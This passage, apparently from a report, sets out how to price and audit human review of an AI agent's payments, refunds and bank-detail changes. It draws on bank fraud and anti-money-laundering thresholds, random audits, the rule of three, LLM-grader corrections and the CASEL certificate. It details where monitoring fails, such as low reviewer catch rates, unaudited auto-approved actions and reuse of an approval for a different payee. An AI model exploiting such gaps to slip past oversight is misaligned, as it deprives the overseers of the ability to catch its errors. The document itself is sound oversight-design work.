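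These limits may change because the EU is replacing its payment rules. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 but that Parliament still had to vote. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the new regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which points to late 2028 at the earliest. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect new technical standards, including the criteria for exemptions, a year after it enters into force. Until then, providers have to follow the limits in the table.

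The new regulation will also link a provider's duty to refund the customer to whether it failed to monitor payments. That would raise the provider's own loss from a missed fraud and so lower the threshold at which a check is worth its cost, even if total harm stayed the same.

### Money-laundering alerts and false positives

Banks waste much more effort on money-laundering alerts. The Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, surveyed 19 banks for a 2018 report. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports.

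If an alert takes $30 of an analyst's time, each report costs $750 in reviews. If the 4% follow-up rate held across all the banks, each report that led to a follow-up would cost nearly $19,000. These figures are rough because one report can combine several alerts or start with a tip from staff, and police may use a report without contacting the bank. A trade group also has an interest in showing that the rules are expensive. Still, the survey shows that a bank learns little from its own results, because the reports it can count show only that an investigator found the customer suspicious.

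A high false-positive rate doesn't prove that a threshold is too low. The company's reviewers find an error in only one of every 500 changes of bank details, yet those checks are its best investment. Similarly, 96% of money-laundering alerts lead nowhere, but whether their threshold is too low depends on *L*, which has no agreed value. The alerts are easier to justify if a single report can stop a trafficking ring, and harder to justify if the authorities never read most reports.

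### Testing above and below the line

Banks therefore tend to ask the narrower question of whether the cut-off separates suspicious activity from the rest. Suppose a rule raises an alert when an account takes in more than $20,000 in cash in a month. In above-the-line testing, analysts review a sample of alerts from just over the cut-off. In below-the-line testing, they review accounts just under it, which would normally get no attention. If they find almost nothing suspicious just above the cut-off, the bank can raise it. If they find a lot of suspicious activity just below, the bank should lower it.

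The bank needs a break-even rate to judge whether enough reviews lead to a justified report. If a review costs $30 and the bank values a justified report at $1,000, reviews are worthwhile when more than 3% of them lead to one. The table shows what a test might find.

| Monthly cash | Accounts sampled | Suspicious | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000–18,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.01–2.8% |
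| $18,000–20,000 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 2.1–8.4% |
| $20,000–22,000 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3.1–10.2% |

The bank should keep reviewing the top group and leave the bottom group unreviewed. Its best estimate supports lowering the cut-off to $18,000, but the bank would need a larger sample of the middle group to be confident.

The test can miss laundering in two ways. It uses the analysts' judgment as the correct answer, so if they all misunderstand a new laundering method, they will miss it on both sides of the threshold. It also covers only activity near the threshold. A launderer who spreads $100,000 across 20 accounts, with $5,000 in each, stays far below any cut-off the bank would test.

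New York State has required banks since 2017 to document their thresholds and to keep assessing whether they are still relevant. The company could test its refund threshold in much the same way, by checking 200 refunds with an estimated error probability just under 7.5% and 200 just over. This is less practical for supplier payments, where the threshold is 0.15%, because most samples of 200 on either side would contain no errors.

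### A bank that capped its alerts

In February 2018, U.S. Bank agreed to pay $613 million to settle cases brought by American prosecutors and regulators, who found that for several years the bank had limited the number of alerts its software produced according to how many staff it had to review them. The bank had also run below-the-line tests, which review transactions that fall just short of triggering an alert. In November 2011, its staff concluded that 30–80% of the transactions reviewed in those tests over the previous year had led to suspicious activity reports. The bank stopped the tests and didn't lower the thresholds.

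When staff is limited, ranking alerts by value is the right way to choose which ones to review. The bank's mistake was to treat the size of its staff as fixed. At $30 a review and a 30% success rate, each extra report would have cost $100, compared with an average of $750 for the banks in the 2018 survey. Calculating the price of the analysts' attention, as the company did for its 50-hour reviewer, would have shown that the bank needed more analysts.

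The case also shows why a company should record both the threshold it would set, based on harm, if it had enough reviewers and the threshold its current reviewers can handle. If it records only one number, people can easily mistake a shortage of reviewers for a judgement that the remaining actions are safe.

### Penalties that reward over-reporting

A bank loses little of its own money when a customer launders the proceeds of a crime, so without penalties it would have little reason to look for laundering. With penalties, the threshold depends on the size of the fine. If a missed case does $1,000 of harm and a review costs $30, the bank should review customers once the chance of laundering reaches 3%. If the bank expects a missed case to cost it $20,000 in fines and legal fees, it will start at 0.15% and review many more innocent customers.

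A needless report to the authorities costs the bank very little, but investigators have to sort through it, and the customer may lose an account. The economist Előd Takáts, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows that high fines can lead banks to report so much that the authorities can no longer tell from the reports which cases matter. He suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee works like a blocking cost because it makes the bank pay for part of the harm from a false alarm.

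American regulators have tried to reduce defensive reporting by clarifying what they expect. In October 2025 they told banks that a transaction near the $10,000 limit for reporting cash doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report, and that banks needn't document a decision not to file one. This makes it easier not to file, but banks mindful of the U.S. Bank settlement may still prefer to.

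The company could create the same incentive by accident. If it disciplines a reviewer for approving a wrong $2,000 payment but never notices the correct payments she blocks, she will block anything unusual. To prevent this, its record of her errors should also include the $20 cost of each correct payment she blocks.

### What agent approvals can borrow

Turan argues that approving an agent's actions differs from detecting bank fraud because banks eventually learn which transactions were fraudulent. They can then check whether people or software predict fraud better and use whichever does. Reviewers of agents may never agree on whether a command was too risky. This is true of many coding actions, but the company's work includes both kinds of action. A payment to the wrong supplier usually comes to light, as fraud does. An excessive refund or a tactless message may not, so in those cases the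 company is more like a bank looking for money launderers.

The company also has far less data. Probabl's two days of card payments contained 492 frauds, which is low for training a model, according to the tutorial. At 14.5 wrong supplier payments a month, the company would need 34 months to collect as many, and it would probably have changed the agent's model several times by then. The company therefore has to rely more on simple rules and on what it knows about how payments go wrong.

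Thieves adjust to stay under a threshold, which an agent making honest mistakes doesn't do. The EU's limits are public, so a thief with a stolen card can keep each payment under €250. For payments up to €30, the law therefore adds a running limit. A provider can skip the second proof only until the customer's payments since the last proof total more than €100, or until there have been five in a row. The company could add a running limit for refunds too, so that nobody can collect hundreds of small ones without a person noticing.

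Two other details of the EU rules would suit an agent well. Customers must prove their identity when they add someone to a list of trusted payees, but providers needn't ask again for each payment to that person. This puts the check where a single mistake can affect many payments, just as the company checks every change of bank details. The customer's code is valid for only one amount and one payee, and changing either cancels it. An approval gate needs the same protection, so that an agent can't use a reviewer's approval of $500 for one supplier to send $5,000 to another.

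## Auditing a random sample of auto-approved actions

A company usually learns whether a payment was wrong when a reviewer checks it, but it may learn of an error in an auto-approved payment only if someone complains. Suppose the company reviews the 1,100 supplier payments a month with the highest error probabilities and lets the other 1,800 through. A perfect reviewer finds about 13 errors among the 1,100. The reviewer's records would be the same whether the other 1,800 contained two errors or 20, a difference of $36,000 a month.

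Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants release on bail, so its records contain no outcomes for people who stayed in jail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles their diagnosis.

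Lakkaraju and colleagues work around the gap by using differences between decision makers, such as strict and lenient judges. Software that applies one threshold to every payment provides no such differences. Other statistical corrections need every case to have some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely true, because the cases people find easiest never get one. Without such assumptions, the data usually narrow the answer only to a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds for decisions by people such as judges.

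*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical conference where AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. Without checking the other 800, the conference can't tell whether the AI reviewers found all of the acceptable papers or only 13% of them, and no amount of agreement between them would determine the true share. Judging a random sample of 192 of those 800 papers would estimate the number of acceptable papers they missed to within 50, with 95% confidence.

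A company can estimate how often its software wrongly approves actions by having someone check an audit sample, a random selection of auto-approved actions, afterwards. Because the selection is random, the sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all auto-approved actions.

### Running the audit

The company first has to define an error. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian version of an international standard for financial auditors, calls for a clear understanding of what counts as an error, so that the auditor includes everything relevant and nothing else. For supplier payments, an error could mean money sent to the wrong account, in the wrong amount, or for something the company didn't owe. A payment filed under the wrong office would not count.

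Software should then draw the sample with a random number generator and record each payment's chance of selection. People who pick items by hand tend to avoid files that are hard to find. Taking every 50th payment is also risky if the list has a pattern. If the agent pays the same 50 suppliers in the same order each week, the auditor will check the same supplier every time.

The auditor should see the invoice, the purchase order and the bank record, but not the agent's stated error probability, which could make a "safe" payment seem less worth reading. Under the AUASB standard, an item that the auditor can't check counts as an error. This is harsh when errors are rare, since one lost invoice could be the only error in a sample of 2,000. The standard also requires the auditor to do extra work before treating an error as a one-off, to establish with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't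 represent the rest.

Finally, the company estimates the error rate, with a range, and moves the threshold if necessary. Suppose an auditor finds ten errors in 2,000 payments that the agent had given a 0.1% chance of error. The observed rate is 0.5%, and its plausible range, 0.24% to 0.92%, is entirely above the 0.15% threshold, so these payments should go to a reviewer. This audit can also find problems among the payments that looked safest, which a bank's below-the-line test would miss because it samples only cases near the cut-off.

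### The rule of three

An auditor of a good agent will often find nothing wrong, and a clean sample doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If each payment independently has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* payments are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, find the highest plausible rate by setting this chance to a small number, such as 5%:

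(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With a higher error rate, more than 95% of samples this size would have contained at least one error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their own series of operations.

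The 2,000 clean checks needed for the 0.15% threshold cost $6,000 at $3 each. But the company might not get a clean sample even if the agent meets the threshold.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 2,000 checks |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 37% |
| 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.15% | 5% |

Payments to established suppliers have an error rate of 0.11%, so they belong below the threshold, yet this test would fail them nine times out of ten. The company should plan a larger sample that allows for some errors. A sample with one error needs about 3,200 checks to put the upper bound at 0.15%, and a sample with two needs about 4,200.

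The formula also requires independent checks. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found no errors among 178 claims by an AI code reviewer but declined to use the rule of three as a bound, partly because the claims came from repeated runs on eight cases. If the company's agent pays suppliers in batches of 20 that are all right or all wrong together, 2,000 payments from 100 batches count as only 100 independent checks, so the upper bound is 3%.

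### When the auditor misses errors

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report that a drug caused none. An auditor who catches 60% of errors will observe only 0.6 times the true error rate. The upper bound becomes 3/(0.6*n*), or 5/*n*, so the company needs about 3,300 checks that find no errors, at a cost of about $10,000. With a catch rate of 13.6%, like that of Anthropic's testers, the company would need about 14,700 such checks.

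The catch rate is an estimate. If a test with 30 planted errors narrows it only to between 41% and 77%, the audit could need anywhere from 2,600 to 4,900 clean checks. Giving the auditor more time per payment may cost less than adding thousands of checks.

False alarms distort the estimate too. If the auditor also objects to a share *f* of correct payments, the share flagged is *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the equivalent equation for the true rate:

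*p* = (share flagged − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

With *d* at 60% and *f* at 3%, an auditor would flag about 60 of 2,000 payments if none were wrong and 62 if 0.15% were wrong. Chance alone moves the count by about 15 either way, so an auditor can't use the formula to distinguish these cases. A second person should examine every flagged payment, which adds only about $180. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when *d* is close to *f*. At a catch rate of 13.6%, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would move the estimate of *p* by more than nine percentage points.

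### Upper bound or average?

Using the rule of three's upper bound on the error rate is stricter than the basic rule requires. Expected loss depends on the average of the plausible error rates, weighted by how likely each is, and this average can be far below the upper bound.

Suppose the company's experience with similar agents is worth about as much as seeing one error in 500 payments. After *n* checks that find no errors, its average estimate of the error rate is 1/(500 + *n*), which falls below 0.15% after 167 checks, at a cost of about $500. A more pessimistic company that starts from one error in 100 needs 567 checks, which is still far fewer than 2,000.

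*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues for using the average estimate and shows that a cautious bound can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's cautious bound for the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, about a third of the 5.3% given by the average estimate.

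This approach has a weakness: its answer depends on the starting belief, and a sample with no errors provides little data to correct a bad one. If the company wants to convince a regulator or an insurer who doesn't share its starting belief, the 95% bound is the better standard. For the company's own decisions about ordinary payments, the average is enough if the company wrote down its starting belief before the audit. Neither figure covers rare extreme losses, because an audit of this size will almost certainly not include any.

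### Spending a fixed audit budget

Each month the company automatically approves 7,000 refunds and 2,610 payments to established suppliers. If it can audit 300 of these actions, a simple random sample would contain about 220 refunds and 80 payments, although the payments account for slightly more of the expected loss and their possible costs vary far more.

Stratified sampling divides the actions into classes and samples each class separately. The estimate of total loss is most precise when each class's share of the audits is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its losses. If every error in a class costs *L*, the standard deviation is *L*√[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is $5.60 for a refund and about $66 for a payment. The best split is therefore 55 refunds and 245 payments. This lowers the standard error of the estimated monthly loss from about $19,500 to $12,300. The loss itself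 is only about $11,400, so even with this split the company needs many months of audits to get a useful estimate.

Because payments differ in size, financial auditors use monetary-unit sampling, in which they select individual dollars at random and examine the payment that contains each one. A $10,000 payment is therefore ten times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. This focuses review on the payments that could lose the most money, but it is poor at finding underpayments, because a $10 payment that should have been $10,000 has almost no chance of selection. A change of bank details has no amount, so this method can never select it.

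When some payments are more likely to be picked than others, the raw error rate in the sample is misleading. The company has to weight each audited payment by one divided by its chance of selection. A payment with a one-in-20 chance stands for 20 payments. Here is an invented audit of three months of payments to established suppliers:

| Payment size | Let through | Audited | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors | Estimated loss |
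|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 7,000 | 350 | 20 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| $10,000 or more | 830 | 415 | 2 | 2 | 4 | $16,000 |

The two errors in the sample lost $5,000 and $3,000 after recoveries. Each represents two errors among all the auto-approved payments, so the estimated total loss is $16,000. The reweighted error rate is 4 in 7,830, or 0.05%, and the average loss is about $2 per payment, which is less than the cost of a check. The raw error rate of 2 in 765, or 0.26%, would wrongly suggest reviewing everything. For the large payments alone, the average loss is about $19, so the company should probably review those and keep auto-approving the rest. The $19 estimate is based on only two errors, so its plausible range is roughly $2 to $70.

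The audit found no errors among small payments, but a single error there would have counted as 20 and raised the overall rate to 0.31%. Sampling fewer actions from a class reduces the number of audits, but it gives each sampled action more weight and makes the estimate depend more on chance. No class should therefore have a very small chance of selection unless its errors cause little loss.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) simulates audits of this kind. Sampling transactions in proportion to their value required fewer checks than sampling them all equally, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Accurate AI scores reduced the number of checks further, and a version of the method designed for scores of unknown quality learned to ignore bad ones. But every simulated transaction was at least slightly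 misstated, and the audits aimed only to narrow the misstated share of the money to a range 2.5 to 5 percentage points wide. Most of the company's payments are exactly right, and it needs a much finer estimate, so the reduction in checks could be smaller.

### Adding machine grades

A language model could grade all 7,000 refunds for less than a person would charge to check a few hundred. But if the company treats those grades as correct, the model's mistakes will bias the estimate, and grading more refunds won't remove the bias. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that researchers who make the same assumption when planning a study will also choose too small a sample.

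Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of human labels to correct the bias. The corrected estimate is:

average machine grade on the unlabelled items − average of (machine grade − human label) on the labelled items

Suppose a person checks 400 random refunds and finds ten errors, or 2.5%. The model flags 18 of the same 400, or 4.5%, made up of nine of the ten errors and nine false alarms. It therefore overstates the error rate by two percentage points. The model flags 4% of the other 6,600 refunds, and subtracting the two points gives an estimated error rate of 2% for that group.

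| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Machine grades alone | 4.0% | ±0.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 2.5% | ±1.5 points |
| Machine grades with the correction | 2.0% | ±1.6 points |
| Correction with a tuned weight | 2.3% | ±1.2 points |

The machine grades alone have the smallest margin of error but the worst estimate, because the margin doesn't include their bias. The plain correction removes the bias but is slightly less precise than the human labels alone, because here the false alarms add as much noise as the correct flags remove. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine's contribution by a weight chosen from the data, about 0.47 in this case. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 680 human labels. All four estimates are well below the 7.5% threshold for refunds, so the decision would be the same with any of them.

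The method helps much less with supplier payments. At an error rate of 0.1%, 400 human labels will usually contain no errors, so the company can't learn what share of errors the model misses. It can still use the model's grades to choose which payments to check: all those the model flags and a random sample of the rest. The unflagged payments will have a lower error rate, but showing how low still takes about as many error-free checks as before.

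### CASEL's certificate

CASEL, the program by Zhang and colleagues that chooses between several checks, includes a more formal version of the audit. It certifies a threshold below which actions may run without a check. The certificate covers an average loss per action, with each error scored from 0 to 1 by its consequence, and the operator sets a limit *ε* on that average. Zhang and colleagues fix a list of *K* candidate thresholds before collecting any data. A candidate passes if:

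average loss in the sample + √[ln(*K*/*δ*)/(2*n*)] ≤ *ε*

Here *n* is the number of sampled actions that the threshold would auto-approve, and *δ* is the accepted chance that at least one passing threshold breaks the limit. The square-root term adds a safety margin for sampling error, and dividing *δ* among the candidate thresholds corrects for testing several of them.

The proof needs independent records. Actions in the same task influence one another, so Zhang and colleagues keep only one randomly chosen action from each 20-action task. In their simulation, 40,000 records therefore required 40,000 tasks. With 20 candidates and *δ* at 10%, the margin was still about 0.010. The actions that CASEL ran directly had a true average loss of only 0.0048, but the rule certified nothing at limits below 0.014 and couldn't certify all of those actions until the limit reached 0.015. With 160,000 records,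 the margin fell to about 0.005, and the rule could certify a limit of 0.009. No certified threshold exceeded its limit in any run, so the certificate is valid but very conservative.

That margin makes it useless for very rare errors. If a score of 1 stands for a $50,000 loss, a margin of 0.010 equals $500 per action, while the company is deciding whether to spend $3. As an error rate, 0.010 is 1%, nearly seven times the threshold for supplier payments. Lowering the margin to 0.15% would take about 1.2 million auto-approved payments, even if none were wrong.

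This is because the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for any losses between 0 and 1, including losses that are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The margin doesn't account for how little the results vary when errors are rare, and it shrinks only with the square root of *n*. The rule of three uses the exact chance of a clean sample, and its bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. With the same 20 candidates and the same *δ*, an exact calculation would need about 3,500 clean checks. The gap is smaller for Chang and Zhang's conference, where Hoeffding's inequality requires 473 papers and an exact calculation requires 192.

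The certificate works well enough for common errors. If a sample of refunds shows a 2% error rate, about 880 independent records are enough to certify that the true rate is below 7.5%.

### Late discoveries and new models

Some errors can't be detected on the day of the audit. For example, a fraudulent invoice can look valid until the real supplier asks to be paid. The company should therefore check each audited payment twice, once within a week and again after, say, 90 days. If the first check found 70% of the errors eventually discovered in older samples, the company can assume that it also catches 70% in recent samples. It would then need to check about 2,900 payments without finding an error, instead of 2,000.

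A company that waits for complete results may be running a different model by the time it has them. Suppose the agent's model changes after 1,200 clean checks and the next 800 are also clean. Pooling all 2,000 appears to put the error rate below 0.15%, but only the last 800 tested the new model, and those alone give an upper bound of 0.38%. The company could count each old check as a fraction of a new one, but it would have to guess the fraction.

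An audit of 500 payments a month takes four months to reach 2,000. If the company updates the model every three months, the audit will never reach 2,000 payments for any one version. The company should either concentrate its audits in the weeks after each update or keep reviewing the payments. The audit log should record every change to the model, its instructions and its tools.

### When to stop

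The simplest plan is to fix the sample size in advance and wait for all the results before deciding. People seldom do this, because they see results as they arrive. Suppose the company plans 2,000 checks, extends to 3,200 if it finds an error, and extends to 4,200 if it finds a second. Each test on its own wrongly passes payments with a 0.15% error rate at most 5% of the time, but having three chances to pass raises that to about 9%. Restarting the count after every error is worse, because any agent will eventually produce 2,000 correct payments in a row.

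Shekhar and colleagues use confidence intervals that stay valid no matter when the auditor stops sampling. The auditor bets against the claim that the error rate is 0.15%, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Someone making fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20, so if the auditor's money grows that much, the company can reject the claim.

Betting all the money on each payment being correct multiplies it by 1.0015 after each correct payment. The total reaches 20 times the original stake after 2,000 checks with no errors, the same number the rule of three gives, but one error loses everything. Betting half each time leaves some money after an error. Reaching 20 times the stake then takes about 4,000 checks with no errors, and each error adds about 920 more. The company can look at the results every day and stop as soon as the total reaches 20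 times the stake.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the procedure choose how to check each item. It can use a machine grade, a human check, or a machine grade followed by a human check if the grade leaves enough doubt. It stops when the evidence for one of two error rates is strong enough. In the paper's numerical tests, the procedure cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only human checks or only machine grades. The saving was largest when the cost of human checks was moderate.

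The company should also stop auditing when a better estimate would be worth less than it costs. Showing that the 0.11% error rate for established suppliers is below 0.15% would typically take about 25,000 checks, which cost $75,000. Approving these payments without review saves only about $2,000 a month, so the audit would take about three years to pay for itself.

A small permanent sample is still worth keeping because it can reveal a sudden rise in the error rate. If a fault raises the rate to 5%, 50 random checks a month, which cost $150, have a 92% chance of finding at least one error in the first month. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, the chance is 22%, and the company may not notice for several months.

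## A full calculation and its sensitivity to the inputs

The company can now price whole policies with a realistic reviewer, instead of the perfect one assumed at the start. The average cost of an action that a person reviews is:

*c* + (1 − *p*)*fB* + (1 − *d*)*pL*

The three terms are the costs of the check, of correct actions blocked by mistake, and of errors the reviewer misses. An unreviewed action costs *pL*. The table gives monthly costs with *c* at $3, *f* at 3% and *B* at $20 for every class of action. It compares two catch rates from the experiments with human reviewers.

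| Policy | Checks | Correct actions blocked | Errors let through, *d* = 60% | Total, *d* = 60% | Total, *d* = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $0 | $44,600 | $44,600 | $44,600 |
| Review bank details only | $300 | $60 | $38,600 | $39,000 | $43,600 |
| Review payments and bank details | $9,000 | $1,800 | $21,200 | $32,000 | $50,100 |
| Review everything | $30,000 | $5,900 | $17,800 | $53,700 | $74,400 |

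With a perfect reviewer, checking payments and bank details costs $14,600. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the cost more than doubles, mainly because the missed errors in payments and bank details cause $15,600 of losses, but the policy is still the cheapest of the four. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the policy costs $5,500 more than having no reviewers. The company should then check only bank details, which saves $1,000 a month.

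### Varying one input at a time

The choice between the second and third policies depends on supplier payments. At a 60% catch rate, checking one payment yields an average net gain of $2.40. The next table gives the break-even value of each input, with the others held at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Net gain at low end | Net gain at high end | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
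| *p* | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1% | −$1.20 | $8.41 | 0.30% |
| *L* | $2,000 | $500 to $10,000 | −$2.10 | $26.40 | $1,200 |
| *d* | 60% | 14% to 80% | −$2.20 | $4.40 | 36% |
| *c* | $3 | $2 to $5 | $3.40 | $0.40 | $5.40 |
| *f* | 3% | 1% to 14% | $2.80 | $0.21 | 15% |
| *B* | $20 | $5 to $60 | $2.85 | $1.21 | $100 |

Uncertainty about any one of *p*, *L* and *d* can reverse the decision. Varying the other three inputs over these ranges changes only the size of the gain.

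HM Treasury calls break-even figures switching values and requires officials to calculate them for any option they recommend. In its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), the £2 million initial investment in an invented project could rise by 29%, to about £2.58 million, before the project stopped being worthwhile. For supplier payments, any one of *p*, *L* or *d* could fall by 40% before reaching its switching value.

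*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar reversal with a model that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. When missing a warm day cost five times as much as a human review, sending doubtful days to a reviewer cost slightly more than relying on the model. When a miss cost ten times as much as a review, sending those days to a reviewer cost 19% less. To raise overall accuracy, a reviewer had to be right on more than 93% of the days sent for review, because the model was already right on 93% of them.

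Testing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. Suppose *p* is really 0.4%, *L* is $1,600 and *d* is 50%. Any one of these changes alone leaves a gain of at least $1.20 per payment, but all three together produce a loss of $0.40. The 40% margin applies to the product of the three inputs, so small errors in the same direction can together exceed it. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, criticize health economists for varying one factor at a time in models whose inputs interact like this.

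In the CASEL simulation, Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the software's estimates are too low. Halving every estimated error probability raised the share of harmful tasks from 7.0% to 16.6%, and halving every estimated consequence raised it to 18.8%. An error in *L* can therefore cause as much harm as an error in *p*, although developers usually put more work into estimating *p*.

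### Which input to measure first

The net gain varies most with *L*, but most of that variation is at the high end, where the company would review payments anyway. The input with the widest range therefore isn't always the one to measure first. The value of information accounts for whether a measurement could change the decision to review, and gives an upper limit on what the measurement is worth.

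Suppose the company thinks its reviewer's catch rate, *d*, is equally likely to be 60% or 13.6%. If it reviews payments and bank details without measuring the rate, its average monthly cost is about $41,000, halfway between $32,000 and $50,100. Reviewing only bank details would average $41,300. If the company knew the rate, it would review both at 60% and only bank details at 13.6%, for an average of $37,800, halfway between $32,000 and $43,600. Measuring *d* is therefore worth at most about $3,200 a month.

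Even a small test provides most of this value. The company could plant ten wrong payments, at a cost of $30, and keep reviewing payments if the reviewer stops at least four of them. This rule leads to the wrong choice about 5% of the time, but the test result is still worth about $2,900 a month.

The same calculation with *p* equally likely to be 0.2% or 1% gives a limit of $1,700 a month. With *L* equally likely to be $500 or $10,000, the limit is $3,000. It would still be $3,000 if the higher loss were $1 million, though losses that large would call for a cap on payments. The company should measure *d* first because testing it is worth the most and costs the least. Estimating *p* can take thousands of audited payments, and evidence about *L* comes from only 14 or 15 wrong payments a month.

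*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) shows why the chance of changing a decision is, by itself, a poor guide to what information is worth. In its example, an engineer chooses between three protection systems, and the middle one has the lowest expected total cost. Learning how large the load on the system tends to be would change the choice 37% of the time, and learning the strength of the cheapest system would change it 36% of the time. But learning the load is worth €336,000, while learning the cheapest system's strength is worth €459,000, more than any other fact, even though the engineer currently plans to reject that system. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (2015) likewise warns that a high chance of choosing wrongly can exaggerate the problem when the penalty is small.

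The company might also avoid measuring *d* by dividing its payments into smaller groups. About 4% of payments to new suppliers are wrong, so each has an expected loss of $80, and reviewing them is worthwhile at any catch rate above 4.5%. Payments to established suppliers have an expected loss of $2.22, so even a reviewer who caught every error wouldn't be worth the $3.60 cost of a review, including the cost of blocked payments. Reviewing only new suppliers and bank details costs $26,100 a month at a 60% catch rate and $41,500 at 13.6%. Both totals are lower than those of every policy in the first table, so the company can adopt this policy without knowing *d*. The policy does depend on the two error rates, but the rate for established suppliers could more than double before a reviewer with a 60% catch rate was worth paying for.

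### A simulation of US food-aid payments

Chohlas-Wood (2026) analysed a real review problem in much the same way in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. SNAP helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, a state whose overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of benefits will have to pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff check cases before paying benefits, but they can't check every case.

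The simulation compares three ways to direct the checks:

- A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
- An AI system reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check.
- Staff check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, then search cases without flags.

Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on federal audit records from 2022 and 2023 and tested all three methods on records from 2024. The simulation assumes that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be real, but no AI system read any files. Staff take five minutes to check a flag and correct 80% of the real errors. An ordinary search of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time.

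The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6% (26 states and Washington, D.C.) got below it.

| Assumption | Risk model alone | AI flags alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 25 | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% | 25 | 21 | 27 |
| Staff correct 60% of flagged errors | 25 | 17 | 24 |
| Staff correct 100% | 25 | 21 | 27 |
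| Ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time | 27 | 19 | 27 |

With flags alone, a drop in detection has the same effect as an equal drop in correction, because an error is removed only if both steps succeed. With the combined method, failed corrections do more harm than missed errors, because staff may still search a case that has no flag but don't search a flagged case again. The results for AI flags alone depend even more on which errors are assumed to leave a trace in the file. Flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on how broad that assumption was.

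Where both methods reached the target, the risk model alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method. This ratio is much less certain than the counts. It falls to 2.8 if ordinary searches succeed as often as flag checks do, and to 3.5 if those searches take five minutes instead of ten. Chohlas-Wood changed one assumption at a time, so the paper doesn't give the combined result of both changes. If their effects multiply, the ratio would be about 1.4.

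Ordinary searches may well be faster than the simulation assumes. In a state case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced staff checked earned and unearned income together in under five minutes, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for the same work. Quick checks might find fewer errors, but a state should time its own staff before it pays for an AI system, especially since the simulation's costs don't include building one.

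The case for checking before payment is much stronger than the case for AI. In nearly every state, the estimated cost of enough checks was far below the smallest penalty, so a state could underestimate staff time by a large factor and still save money.

### Judging another organization's thresholds

An insurer, regulator or customer who has to judge thresholds set by someone else should be able to redo the calculation from a written record. For each class of action, the record should include a definition of an error, a value and range for each of the six inputs, and the source and date of each figure. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guide to checking analysis, also recommends recording who made each assumption, who approved it and how much it affects the result. It requires a formal check by someone independent of the analyst and a note of any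 conditions on which the analysis depends. For an AI agent, one of those conditions is the version of the model.

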